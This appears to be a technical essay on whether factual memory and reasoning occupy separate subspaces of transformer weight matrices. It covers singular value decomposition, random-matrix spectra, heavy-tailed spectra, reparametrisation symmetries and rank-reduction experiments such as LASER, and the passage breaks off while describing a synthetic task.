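# Do Reasoning and Factual Memory Occupy Separate Subspaces of Transformer Weights? Spectral Evidence and Tests

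## The question and the linear algebra it needs

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most of what it learns in training is stored in weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that each map a layer's input vector to an output vector. The model can name the capital of France without being given a source, and it can also draw a conclusion from new premises in the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether these two abilities, factual recall and reasoning, depend on different directions inside the same weight matrices. If they do, an engineer could delete or update facts (private data, say, or the name of a minister who has left office) without harming reasoning, and a small model might reason well while storing few facts. If they share directions, removing facts will usually impair reasoning somewhat.

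The hope for small models is often called the "cognitive core", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, for a model stripped of knowledge but not of problem-solving. Some behavioural evidence supports the idea. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 24 benchmarks and found that, within a model family, knowledge scores rose with size more reliably than reasoning scores. Some models with three or four billion parameters were already competitive at reasoning. But larger models also differ in training data and design, as Wang and colleagues point out, and benchmark scores are weak evidence of where in the weights either ability sits.

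### Weight matrices as maps between directions

At each position in the text, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream, often thousands of numbers long. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every layer as "reading" from this vector through one linear map and "writing" to it by adding the output of another. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier positions to draw on, the value matrix extracts content from those positions, and the output matrix maps that content into the vector added at the current position. A feed-forward layer (MLP) works on one position at a time. Its first matrix maps the residual stream to a wider hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on the hidden units, and a second matrix maps the result back.

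The feed-forward layers are the part of a transformer most often proposed as the place where facts are stored. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each hidden unit has a "key", a vector that responds to some pattern in the text, and a "value", a vector that favours the tokens likely to come next. In this account, the layer's first matrix holds the keys and the second holds the values.

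Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The rotation would change every individual number but preserve the relations between directions. Individual weights are therefore the wrong unit for locating a fact in the residual stream, which is why the dispute is about directions and subspaces.

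### A worked singular value decomposition

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1). A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding some chosen directions. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part that lies inside the subspace and drops the rest. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent output directions it can produce. A rank-one matrix has only one, and can be written as uvᵀ. Given an input x, it returns u multiplied by the number vᵀx, which measures how far x extends along v.

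The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of such rank-one parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The input directions v₁, v₂, … are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the output directions u₁, u₂, …. The strengths σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values, in descending order. Each rank-one part, together with its strength, is a singular component. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) describes the same formula as a read-in by the v's followed by a read-out along the u's, weighted by the strengths.

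Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1). The two inputs are orthogonal, and so are the two outputs, which means that these are the directions the SVD is after. Scaled to length one, they are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 on the input side, u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10 on the output side. The singular values are 3√5, about 6.7, and √5, about 2.2. Multiplied out, the two components are:

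```
[ 3  0 ]     [ 1.5  1.5 ]     [  1.5  -1.5 ]
[ 4  5 ]  =  [ 4.5  4.5 ]  +  [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

For the input (1, 0), the strong component contributes (1.5, 4.5) and the weak one contributes (1.5, −0.5), which add up to W's output, (3, 4). Dropping the weak component, which is called rank reduction, leaves a rank-one matrix. This matrix maps (1, 0) to (1.5, 4.5) and (1, −1) to zero, and all its outputs are multiples of (1, 3). Projecting each input onto v₁ and then applying the original W gives the same result, so deleting a singular component is equivalent to discarding one input direction before the multiplication.

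The singular components of any matrix are orthogonal by construction, even if the matrix is filled with random numbers. Finding orthogonal components in a trained matrix is therefore not evidence that recall and reasoning are separate. That claim needs evidence that recall depends on some components and reasoning on others. The algebra also doesn't guarantee that either ability lines up with the singular directions, since the same matrix can be split up in many other ways.

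### What "separate subspaces" can mean

Suppose that recall depends on one part of a weight matrix, A, and reasoning on another part, B. To call them separate could be any of these claims:

- **Input separation:** A and B respond to orthogonal input directions. A vector that lies wholly along A's directions produces nothing from B.
- **Output separation:** A and B write along orthogonal output directions. The same input may set off both, but a later layer can still pick up one contribution without the other.
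- **Matrix separation:** A and B are orthogonal in the space of whole matrices. Multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and the sum is zero.

For rank-one parts, the dot product of the matrices is the product of the dot products of their output and input directions: ⟨u₁v₁ᵀ, u₂v₂ᵀ⟩ = (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂). The matrices are therefore orthogonal if either factor is zero. Suppose two parts, u₁vᵀ and u₂vᵀ, share an input direction v but have orthogonal output directions u₁ and u₂. With v = (1, 0), u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), the first matrix has a single 1 in its top left corner and the second has a single 1 in its bottom left corner. They have no non-zero entry in common, so they are orthogonal as matrices. Yet both respond only to the first coordinate of the input, and by the same amount, so blocking the direction v to remove the first would also remove the second.

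Matrix separation can mean even less for parts of higher rank. The 2×2 identity matrix is orthogonal to the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, because 1 − 1 = 0. Yet both matrices act on every input direction and produce output along every output direction. Matrix separation follows from either input separation or output separation, but it implies neither.

The difference shows up in trained models. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on solved mathematics problems by learning a low-rank update to its attention matrices. They compared the updates from runs that differed only in their random seed. At the lowest learning rate, the cosine between the two whole updates was 0.07 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 orthogonal). The leading input directions also agreed at only 0.07, but the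 leading output directions agreed at 0.99. Nikolich and colleagues trace the input mismatch to the random starting values of the fine-tuning method. Error did not rise at any point as they blended one update into the other, and they conclude that the runs had found functionally the same solution. Two nearly orthogonal updates can therefore implement the same skill, so a small cosine alone is not good evidence of separate abilities.

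Matrix separation is still worth having, for a reason that Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, make precise. Consider the gradient of the error on recall questions, the direction in weight space along which that error changes fastest, and the corresponding gradient for reasoning questions. A small step in the weights changes the reasoning error by roughly the dot product of the step with the reasoning gradient. If the step has size η along the recall gradient, and the cosine between the gradients is at most δ in absolute value, then the reasoning error changes by at most

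η · δ · ‖recall gradient‖ · ‖reasoning gradient‖

plus terms of order η². With δ near zero, one could push facts out of the model at almost no first-order cost to reasoning. Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.11, give or take 0.07, in a model of half a billion parameters. Their comparison task, however, was answering from supplied text, and they acknowledge that they did not measure the cosine with mathematical reasoning. The bound also covers small steps only. Removing a whole component is a large step, for which the neglected terms may dominate. And any cosine has to be judged against what chance would produce in a space of that size.

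### What counts as memory and what counts as reasoning

Reasoning and factual memory are less precisely defined than subspaces. The working definitions below largely follow the task groups in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025).

| Term | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | Reproduce a training passage word for word from its opening | Continue a novel from its first line |
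| Factual recall (closed-book) | Answer from the weights, with no source text | "What is the capital of France?" |
| Open-book answering | Find the answer in text that the prompt supplies | A trivia question with the relevant Wikipedia page attached |
| Arithmetic | Compute an exact number | 30 + 60 |
| Reasoning | Derive an answer by combining or transforming information, ideally information in the prompt | Apply the rules of an invented language that the prompt sets out |

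Verbatim memorisation has the firmest definition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) calls a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model, always choosing the most likely next token, produces it when prompted with k tokens that precede it in the training data. Merullo and colleagues use this test with 64 tokens of prompt and 48 of continuation. A match does not prove memorisation, because some text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on comparable Wikipedia passages from outside the training data. For continuations of 10 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model reproduced the unseen passages about 24% as often as the training ones. This problem is greatest for short strings, so it affects the 48-token test less than Merullo and colleagues' second test set, which consists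 of famous quotations and requires the model to supply only the last eight tokens. Memorised text may also not be all of one kind. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts it into three kinds, and treating them separately improved predictions of which passages a model would reproduce.

Factual recall is harder to place. A model must learn specific facts in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but such a fact is not tied to any one sentence, and the model can use it in wordings it never saw in training. A fact may also be stored in more than one place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports, across four models and five datasets, sets of parameters specific to one fact in one question format. An edit could therefore remove a fact from fill-in-the-blank questions but leave it available in multiple-choice ones, and a study that tested only the first format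 would overstate what it had deleted.

Although arithmetic looks like reasoning from the outside, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that models do it with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple rule, such as responding when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. The paper found neither a general algorithm nor a store of memorised sums. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, by Merullo and colleagues at the research company Goodfire, compares these heuristics to the multiplication tables that people rely on for mental arithmetic. Whether arithmetic counts as reasoning or memory matters because mathematics benchmarks are a standard measure of reasoning, and a model can fail a problem by getting a sum wrong at the end of a sound argument.

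After surveying definitions of reasoning, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) concludes that the meaning of the word is "not clear at all". Wang and colleagues distinguish reasoning from retrieval by the amount of intermediate transformation. Retrieval needs little or none, reasoning needs more, and most tasks involve both. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, defining reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has been found so far. They argue that a single pass through a transformer, whose depth is fixed, cannot in general do this, and that the model has to write out intermediate steps. If they are right, no subspace of one matrix could "contain" reasoning. Experiments could show at most that reasoning fails without a particular subspace.

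Nwadike and colleagues also explain that the same question can test reasoning in one model and memory in another, so a benchmark's label doesn't establish which one a given model is using. A model that has seen three problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen ten thousand can complete the next by familiarity. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, treat memorisation differently, as the failure to generalise to altered versions of a familiar problem. To sort one large benchmark, they had another language model, GPT-4o, score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), then split the questions at a score of 0.5. Programming tasks fell near the boundary between memory and reasoning in the internal activations of the models they studied. Any measured separation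 between "recall" and "reasoning" depends on how researchers define and label the two.

### Three rival hypotheses

On the **clean partition** view, recall and reasoning depend on distinct parts of the weights, and researchers can damage either without harming the other. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) states the test for this: disrupting the recall circuits should impair retrieval and spare reasoning, "and vice versa". Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If researchers find only edits that harm recall and spare reasoning, recall may just be the more fragile of two abilities that rely on the same weights. They would also need to find an edit that harms reasoning and spares recall.

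On the continuum hypothesis, directions in the weights differ in how widely the model uses them, and tasks differ in how much they depend on the narrowly used ones. Merullo and colleagues defend a view of this kind, placing recitation of memorised text at one end, logical reasoning at the other, and arithmetic and closed-book facts in between. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, give a reason to expect it. They measure how sensitive a network's predictions are to each direction in weight space, averaged over a dataset. When many examples share a direction, their contributions to the average add up. Directions that memorise a single example should be largely orthogonal to one another, so averaging shrinks the contribution of each by a factor of about the number of examples. This mechanism sorts directions by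 how many examples share them, not by whether they hold facts or rules, so a very common fact could be stored in widely used directions and a rarely needed rule of inference in narrowly used ones. If the hypothesis is right, removing directions in order, starting with the most narrowly used, should harm tasks by degrees, with no sharp gap between recall and reasoning.

**Thorough sharing** is the hypothesis that facts and reasoning are superposed in the same weights, so that no choice of directions separates them. Peng and colleagues start from this description of ordinary models, although they think further training can undo it. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke suggests a stronger version. People learn techniques of reasoning from concrete examples, and he suspects that a model's techniques may depend on such examples, so that removing the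 examples would remove the techniques too. If so, any edit that removes a broad range of facts should also damage reasoning, whichever directions it targets. Removing a few facts without harm would not count against this hypothesis, because the damage might be too small to detect.

Different layers of one model may also support different hypotheses. When Bernstein and colleagues kept only the most sensitive directions in the first layer of a small image classifier, it retained nearly all its accuracy on ordinary pictures but correctly classified fewer than 30% of the noise images it had memorised. The same procedure in the last layer did not separate performance on the two kinds of image.

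## What a singular-value spectrum shows about training

Before training, a weight matrix holds random numbers, and random matrix theory closely predicts its spectrum. Training changes the entries, so researchers can compare the singular values of a trained matrix with those of a random matrix of the same shape and treat the differences as traces of learning. The comparison takes little compute and needs no data. Some researchers hope it will also show whether a network has memorised its training examples or learned something general.

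### The range of a random matrix

Suppose that a matrix has m rows and n columns, with n at least as large as m, and that its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For large matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the singular values. Almost all of them fall between two edges:

σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m)

A key matrix in Llama-3-8B has 1024 rows and 4096 columns. The square roots of these dimensions are 32 and 64, so if σ is 0.02, the edges are 0.02 × (64 − 32) = 0.64 and 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92. Independent random entries do not explain a singular value of 5 or 0.1 in the trained matrix. Singular values outside the edges are outliers, and those between them form the "bulk". Many papers instead use the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values, so the same range runs from 0.41 to 3.69.

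For a square matrix, the lower edge is zero because √n and √m are equal, so only a rectangular matrix can have outliers below that edge.

A singular value inside the range may still reflect something learned. By a standard result in random matrix theory, adding a rank-one pattern to the random matrix above produces an outlier only if the pattern's strength exceeds σ(mn)^¼, which is about 0.9 here. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) finds the same effect in a simplified, mathematically solvable attention layer trained on synthetic sequences generated by a known target matrix. Once the layer's test error is small, each outlier corresponds to one feature of the target, while features too weak to recover remain in the noise bulk. With more data, the layer recovers further features in order of strength. If the strengths in the target follow a power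 law, the learned spectrum can develop a long tail of large values. This explains how outliers can arise, but the model has Gaussian inputs and uses a single matrix as both query and key, so it does not show that the bulk of a real transformer is noise.

Outliers can also appear without any learned pattern. Adding 0.002, a tenth of the spread, to every entry of the example matrix adds a rank-one part of strength 0.002 × √(1024 × 4096), or about 4.1. This produces an outlier near 4.3, more than twice the upper edge. A useful check is to shuffle the entries of the trained matrix, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. An outlier that survives the shuffle comes from the distribution of the entries, not from how training arranged them.

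### Where trained transformers depart from randomness

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of pretrained BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with the Marchenko–Pastur law. In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed close to the law's prediction for random matrices. In Pythia, block 20 had many more large singular values than block 2, which they attribute to stronger gradients near the output.

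They then asked whether the outlying components had anything to do with the data. For this they used the activation covariance, a matrix that records how the coordinates of a layer's input vary together over many tokens of text. Its eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … are orthogonal directions, and each eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along one of them. For each input singular direction vₖ of the weight matrix, Staats and colleagues took the largest dot product with any eigenvector:

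Oₖ = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ)

An overlap of 1 means the two directions coincide. Random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions would still reach roughly 0.12, because the formula takes the best of many matches.

In the first feed-forward matrix of BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was considerably lower in the bulk. In the query matrix of Llama's block 10, the overlap was higher for a few large outliers. The attention-output matrix of Pythia's block 10 had no outliers and no notable overlap.

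Pythia's developers released copies of the model saved during training, so Staats and colleagues could also follow the overlap over time. After the first 1,000 updates, the strongest directions of every type of matrix in block 10 already overlapped with the data. The attention-output matrix later lost this overlap, while the query, key and value matrices gained more. In the feed-forward matrices, directions with small singular values showed overlap only in the later stages of training, most strongly in the first of the two matrices. Staats and colleagues point out that the singular values of a rectangular matrix all start well above zero, so training that pushes one below the random range weakens that direction relative to the rest. They suggest that these late components may hold "more sophisticated concepts", but they did not test what the components encode. Experiments that delete small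 singular values show that some affect performance.

Overlap with the data is weaker evidence than it may seem. Each gradient update to a weight matrix is a sum of products of an input vector and an output gradient, so training adds to the matrix only along directions present in the inputs. A layer would therefore align with its data whether it was learning capital cities or rules of inference. The measure also counts a match with any eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, even one along which the data hardly vary. Staats and colleagues computed that matrix from Wikipedia articles and books, without separating text that requires recall from text that requires reasoning.

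The results of a larger survey need more cautious interpretation. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outlier singular values in the attention matrices of 11 models and found that query matrices usually had the most. In LLaMA-2-7B, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values in each query matrix counted as outliers, compared with 1,392 in each value matrix.

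Much of that total probably comes from the threshold. To estimate the noise level, Dewage and colleagues divide the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix of pure noise, this estimate is far too low. With the standard formula for the upper edge, the resulting threshold would classify about 31% of the singular values as outliers, when almost none are. In the survey's square matrices, 33% to 39% of singular values are classified as outliers. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is approximate but call the error slight.

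The same problem affects Dewage and colleagues' finding about value matrices. In models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key head and one value head, they report far fewer outliers for values than for queries. In LLaMA-3-8B, the counts are 219 and 1,535 per layer. But the value matrix there has only 1,024 singular values, so outliers make up 21% of its spectrum, against 37% for the query matrix. A pure-noise matrix of the value matrix's shape would have about 13%. Relative to noise, the value matrices do not look less structured than the query matrices. Dewage and colleagues do not claim that everything below the threshold is noise, and deleting components from that region lowered their models' scores.

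### Heavy tails and memorisation

In many trained networks, the density of large eigenvalues of WᵀW falls off gradually, roughly as a power law λ^(−α), with no clean break between the bulk and a few outliers. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large values. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney observed this pattern in work that includes *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), and interpreted the tail as a sign of correlations that training builds up among the weights.

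Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, summarise the six phases that Martin and Mahoney described. A layer begins with a random-looking spectrum, and then a few values bleed out past the edge of the bulk. These values become spikes, the bulk starts to decay, and the spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. In the last phase, the layer loses most of its effective rank. Not every layer passes through all six phases.

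Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher applies this approach by fitting α for each layer. *SETOL* (2025) derives related measures of layer quality from statistical mechanics. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) uses a version of α to set a separate learning rate for each layer of a language model and reports better results than existing methods.

WeightWatcher's guidelines treat an α below 2 as a sign of overfitting. If that were reliable, a spectrum could at least identify layers that memorise. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, tested this on a small network trained for ten million steps on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The network first fitted its training images but did poorly on new ones, then learned to classify new images, and much later lost that ability. The average α at the end of each phase was 4.0, 2.9 and 1.1, respectively. Outliers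 that remained after the weights were shuffled, which Prakash and Martin call "correlation traps", appeared only in the last phase. They link some of these traps to particular training images.

So the network fitted its training set without generalising well at both a high α and a low one. Preen and Smith trained small networks on images and tabular data, then measured how well an attacker could tell which records had been in the training set. Attacks succeeded more often on networks with a high stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A high stable rank indicates a spectrum closer to random, the opposite of the heavy tail that WeightWatcher flags as overfitting, so memorisation evidently has no single spectral signature.

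Prakash and Martin's other experiment is more relevant to facts and rules. They trained a small transformer on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. At peak accuracy, the model answered sums it had not seen in training, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers. Yet they classify nearly all its layers as strongly overfit in every phase, because the power law extends across the whole spectrum. They call the state at peak accuracy "rule-based memorization". Whether or not that name is apt, a very heavy tail can evidently accompany a rule that works on new cases.

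Researchers also dispute whether the tail predicts how good a model is. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) derive a score from the last layer alone. In its simplest form, the score depends on the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean of the squared singular values. A lower score should indicate a better model, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and the models also differ in width, which the score does not fully correct for. During the training of two Pythia models, the score's correlation with test error was above 0.96, but so would be that of many quantities that change steadily during training. Wilson and colleagues report that the score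 failed for vision transformers.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) argue in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that these measures have no causal connection with performance. They trained 100 small networks on handwritten digits and then reset single layers. Resetting a middle layer to its own starting values lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Replacing it with fresh random numbers from the same distribution lowered accuracy to chance. The two operations gave similar values of α, so α could not be used to distinguish a layer that worked from one that made the network fail.

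They also trained networks with each layer's α held fixed in one of three ranges, the highest being 18 to 20. Accuracy was about 90% in all three, compared with 97% for ordinary training. In GPT-2, replacing a whole layer with random numbers often had little effect on performance, even though it moved α far out of its supposedly healthy range. The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence against α than it seems, because the α of a layer the model can do without would matter little anyway, and α could still be informative about the layers the model needs. The digit experiments do establish that a good α is neither necessary nor sufficient for a working layer.

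### What the singular values leave out

The digit experiments illustrate a general limit of the spectrum, which includes only the σ's from the singular value decomposition. Replacing all the u's and v's with other sets of orthogonal directions would change what the layer computes but leave the spectrum exactly the same. Even a complete list of outliers would therefore not show whether one component responds to names of countries and another to the structure of an argument.

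Examining the singular directions as well as the singular values helps, but a direction alone doesn't show whether the model uses it for recall or reasoning either. None of the spectral studies above set out to compare the two. Their evidence concerns departures from randomness, overall accuracy or the leakage of training data.

### Equivalent models with different spectra

Even the σ's are not fixed by what a model does. In one attention head, let x be the residual-stream vector at the current position and y the vector at an earlier one. The head compares them through the dot product of W_Q x and W_K y, which equals xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. Now choose any invertible matrix R, replace W_Q with RW_Q, and replace W_K with (R⁻¹)ᵀW_K. The score becomes

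xᵀW_QᵀRᵀ(R⁻¹)ᵀW_K y = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y

because Rᵀ(R⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use this freedom to argue that some quantities describe one way of writing a model down, not the model itself. As *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) puts it, the training loss depends on the two matrices only through their product.

With R equal to the diagonal matrix with entries 1/2 and 3, a small example looks like this:

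```
               before         after

W_Q           [ 2  0 ]      [ 1  0 ]
              [ 0  1 ]      [ 0  3 ]

W_K           [ 1  0 ]      [ 2   0  ]
              [ 0  1 ]      [ 0  1/3 ]

W_Q^T W_K     [ 2  0 ]      [ 2  0 ]
              [ 0  1 ]      [ 0  1 ]
```

The product is the same, so the two heads behave identically on every input. But the singular values of the query matrix have changed from 2 and 1 to 3 and 1, and its strongest component now reads the second coordinate instead of the first. If an experimenter deletes the weaker query component from each version, the original head loses the second coordinate and the rewritten head loses the first, even though the two heads were indistinguishable before the deletion.

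A more extreme choice is R = (W_QW_Qᵀ)^(−½), which exists whenever the rows of W_Q are linearly independent. It makes every singular value of the head's query matrix equal to 1, which removes any outliers and heavy tail from that matrix. The key matrix changes to compensate.

Many current models, including Llama, restrict this freedom by using rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. R then has to be compatible with those rotations. Yao and colleagues show that one can still rotate each pair and scale it by its own factor, provided the pairs turn at different rates. The example therefore still works if each coordinate stands for a pair. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which considers rotations without scaling, also finds that the only rotations still allowed are those that rotate each pair separately.

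This restriction does not apply to the value and output matrices, because the rotary method does not change the values. *GaugeQuant* describes how to rotate a head's values and undo the rotation in the output matrix. A rotation preserves the singular values of both matrices. But because the head only takes weighted sums of its values, replacing W_V with RW_V and W_O with W_OR⁻¹ cancels in the same way for any invertible R, including ones that change the singular values.

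Normalisation offers another way to change a spectrum. Before a transformer layer reads the residual stream, it usually rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the next matrix W computes WDx from the rescaled vector x. One can store WD as the weight matrix and set every gain to 1, and the output stays the same. Take the matrix from the worked decomposition above, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and suppose that the gains are 2 and 0.5:

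```
[ 3  0 ]   [ 2   0  ]     [ 6   0  ]
[ 4  5 ] x [ 0  0.5 ]  =  [ 8  2.5 ]
```

The singular values change from about 6.7 and 2.2 to about 10.2 and 1.5, and the strongest input direction changes from (0.71, 0.71) to about (0.98, 0.20). In a large matrix, very unequal gains could push singular values past the Marchenko–Pastur edges even if the matrix itself were still random. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different outliers if only one of them folded the gains into the weights.

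By contrast, rotating the whole residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues describe, does not change any singular values. *ARO* (2026) explains that RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, commutes with rotations, so the rotation also leaves the output of models with RMSNorm unchanged once the gains are folded into the weights. Claims about single coordinates, however, can depend on the rotation. Dewage and colleagues report that coordinate 1512 of LLaMA-2-7B's residual stream receives unusually large output weights in all 32 layers, but a rotation could spread that pattern over thousands of coordinates.

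Training is biased towards some equivalent forms over others, which is one reason spectra can still be informative. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, pushes a head's query and key matrices towards matching singular values. Comparisons between matrices trained with the same recipe can therefore be meaningful, but a difference between two models' spectra may reflect their training recipes rather than what they learned.

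Some quantities don't depend on these choices of R and D. Without rotary embeddings, the product W_QᵀW_K is the same for every R. With them, Yao and colleagues use a separate product for each distance between tokens. They also note that the subspace of the residual stream that a head reads from does not depend on R. For the gains, one can use WCWᵀ, the covariance of the layer's outputs, where C is the activation covariance. Folding D into the matrix turns W into WD and C into D⁻¹CD⁻¹, so WCWᵀ does not change.

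## Removing singular components and measuring what is lost

Researchers can test directly what a singular component contributes by deleting it and retesting the model. In rank reduction, they keep only the k largest singular components of a trained matrix, usually without further training, and then test the original and reduced models on the same questions.

By a classical theorem, no matrix of rank k is closer to the original than the one that keeps its k largest singular components. Closeness here is the size of the difference between the matrices, so a small difference can still change the model's answers. Deleting a weak component therefore changes the matrix little, but the model may depend on that component. Experiments seem to contradict each other, since deleting weak components improves a model in some and ruins it in others.

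### Gains from deleting 99% of a matrix

The best-known improvement comes from LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) defined each intervention by the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. For their main results, they tried both feed-forward matrices in every layer, at seven fractions from 0.9 down to 0.01. For GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, that makes 2 × 28 × 7 = 392 candidates. For each dataset, they chose the candidate with the best accuracy on 20% of the examples and reported its accuracy on the other 80%.

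CounterFact is a set of short factual prompts, such as one asking for an actress's mother tongue. The best single-matrix reduction raised GPT-J's accuracy on it from 13.1% to 24.0% by keeping only 1% of the components, about 40 of 4,096, in the first feed-forward matrix of the last layer. Combining reductions in several layers raised accuracy to 29.2%.

The gains depended heavily on where components were removed. In feed-forward layers, removing them did harm early in the model and began to help only from about layer 20. Large cuts to attention matrices did little harm but also brought little improvement. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0, when the cut was in the first feed-forward matrix.

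To see which facts the model had recovered, Sharma and colleagues then searched GPT-J's public training data for passages that mention both the subject and the answer. The largest gains were on facts with few such passages. The model had evidently learned these facts but failed to produce them. To find out why, they rebuilt the matrix from its weak components alone. On the questions that rank reduction had fixed, the model now gave either a wrong answer of the right type or a common word such as "the" or "of". The original model had also mostly given common words on these questions. They hypothesize that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word when all the components are present.

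Two of the paper's checks weaken the link to singular components. Removing the layer completely could also beat keeping the full matrix, though it did worse than the low-rank version. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero in late feed-forward layers also raised accuracy in much the same way. Some of the gain may therefore come from weakening a late layer by any means rather than from deleting particular singular directions.

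### What the LASER benchmarks test

The paper's subtitle is about improving reasoning, but much of its evidence concerns facts. Sharma and colleagues describe CounterFact, FEVER and WikidataQA as tests of world knowledge. Of their eight language tasks, they describe only Epistemic Reasoning as a test of logic. In that task, the model must judge whether one sentence about what people know or believe follows from another.

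| Dataset | What it tests | GPT-J accuracy, % | Llama-2 7B accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Facts | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| WikidataQA | Facts | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| FEVER | Facts, true or false | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| HotpotQA | Harder questions with longer answers | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| Epistemic Reasoning | Logic, two possible labels | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |

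Llama-2's gain of almost 19 points on Epistemic Reasoning, which looks like the best evidence for the subtitle, may be an artefact. GPT-J and RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in missing words, both scored exactly 37.1% before the reduction. Two such different models are very unlikely to match so closely unless both gave the same label almost every time. If so, always giving the other label would score 62.9%, which is close to Llama-2's improved score. Similarly, on TruthfulQA, another two-label task in the study, RoBERTa scored 56.2% before and after the reduction, and Llama-2 rose from 50.5% to exactly 56.2%. The scoring compares the probabilities of the two labels, so a deletion that only made one label more probable overall could raise accuracy without any change in reasoning.

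### Word associations that compete with the answer

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, propose an explanation for why removing weak components suppresses words like "the". They suggest that feed-forward layers learn which word commonly follows which, while attention layers learn to find the answer in the context. After "Madrid is located in", the feed-forward layers favour "the" and the attention layers favour "Spain". Cutting a feed-forward matrix weakens the pull towards "the", so the model predicts "Spain" instead.

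They define a "distributional association" as a prediction that depends only on the last token, and "in-context reasoning" as one that combines several tokens. By this definition, "Madrid is located in" → "Spain" counts as reasoning because the model has to combine the subject with the relation. Under the definitions used here, it is factual recall because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

To study the competition, Chen and colleagues built a task with a vocabulary of 65 ordinary tokens and one noise token. Each sequence has its own correct answer, drawn at random. Whenever a trigger token appears, the next token is the correct answer with probability 1 − α and the noise token with probability α. The sequence ends on a trigger, and the model must predict the next token. It can learn "trigger, then noise" as a fixed association, but it has to look up the correct answer earlier in the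 sequence.

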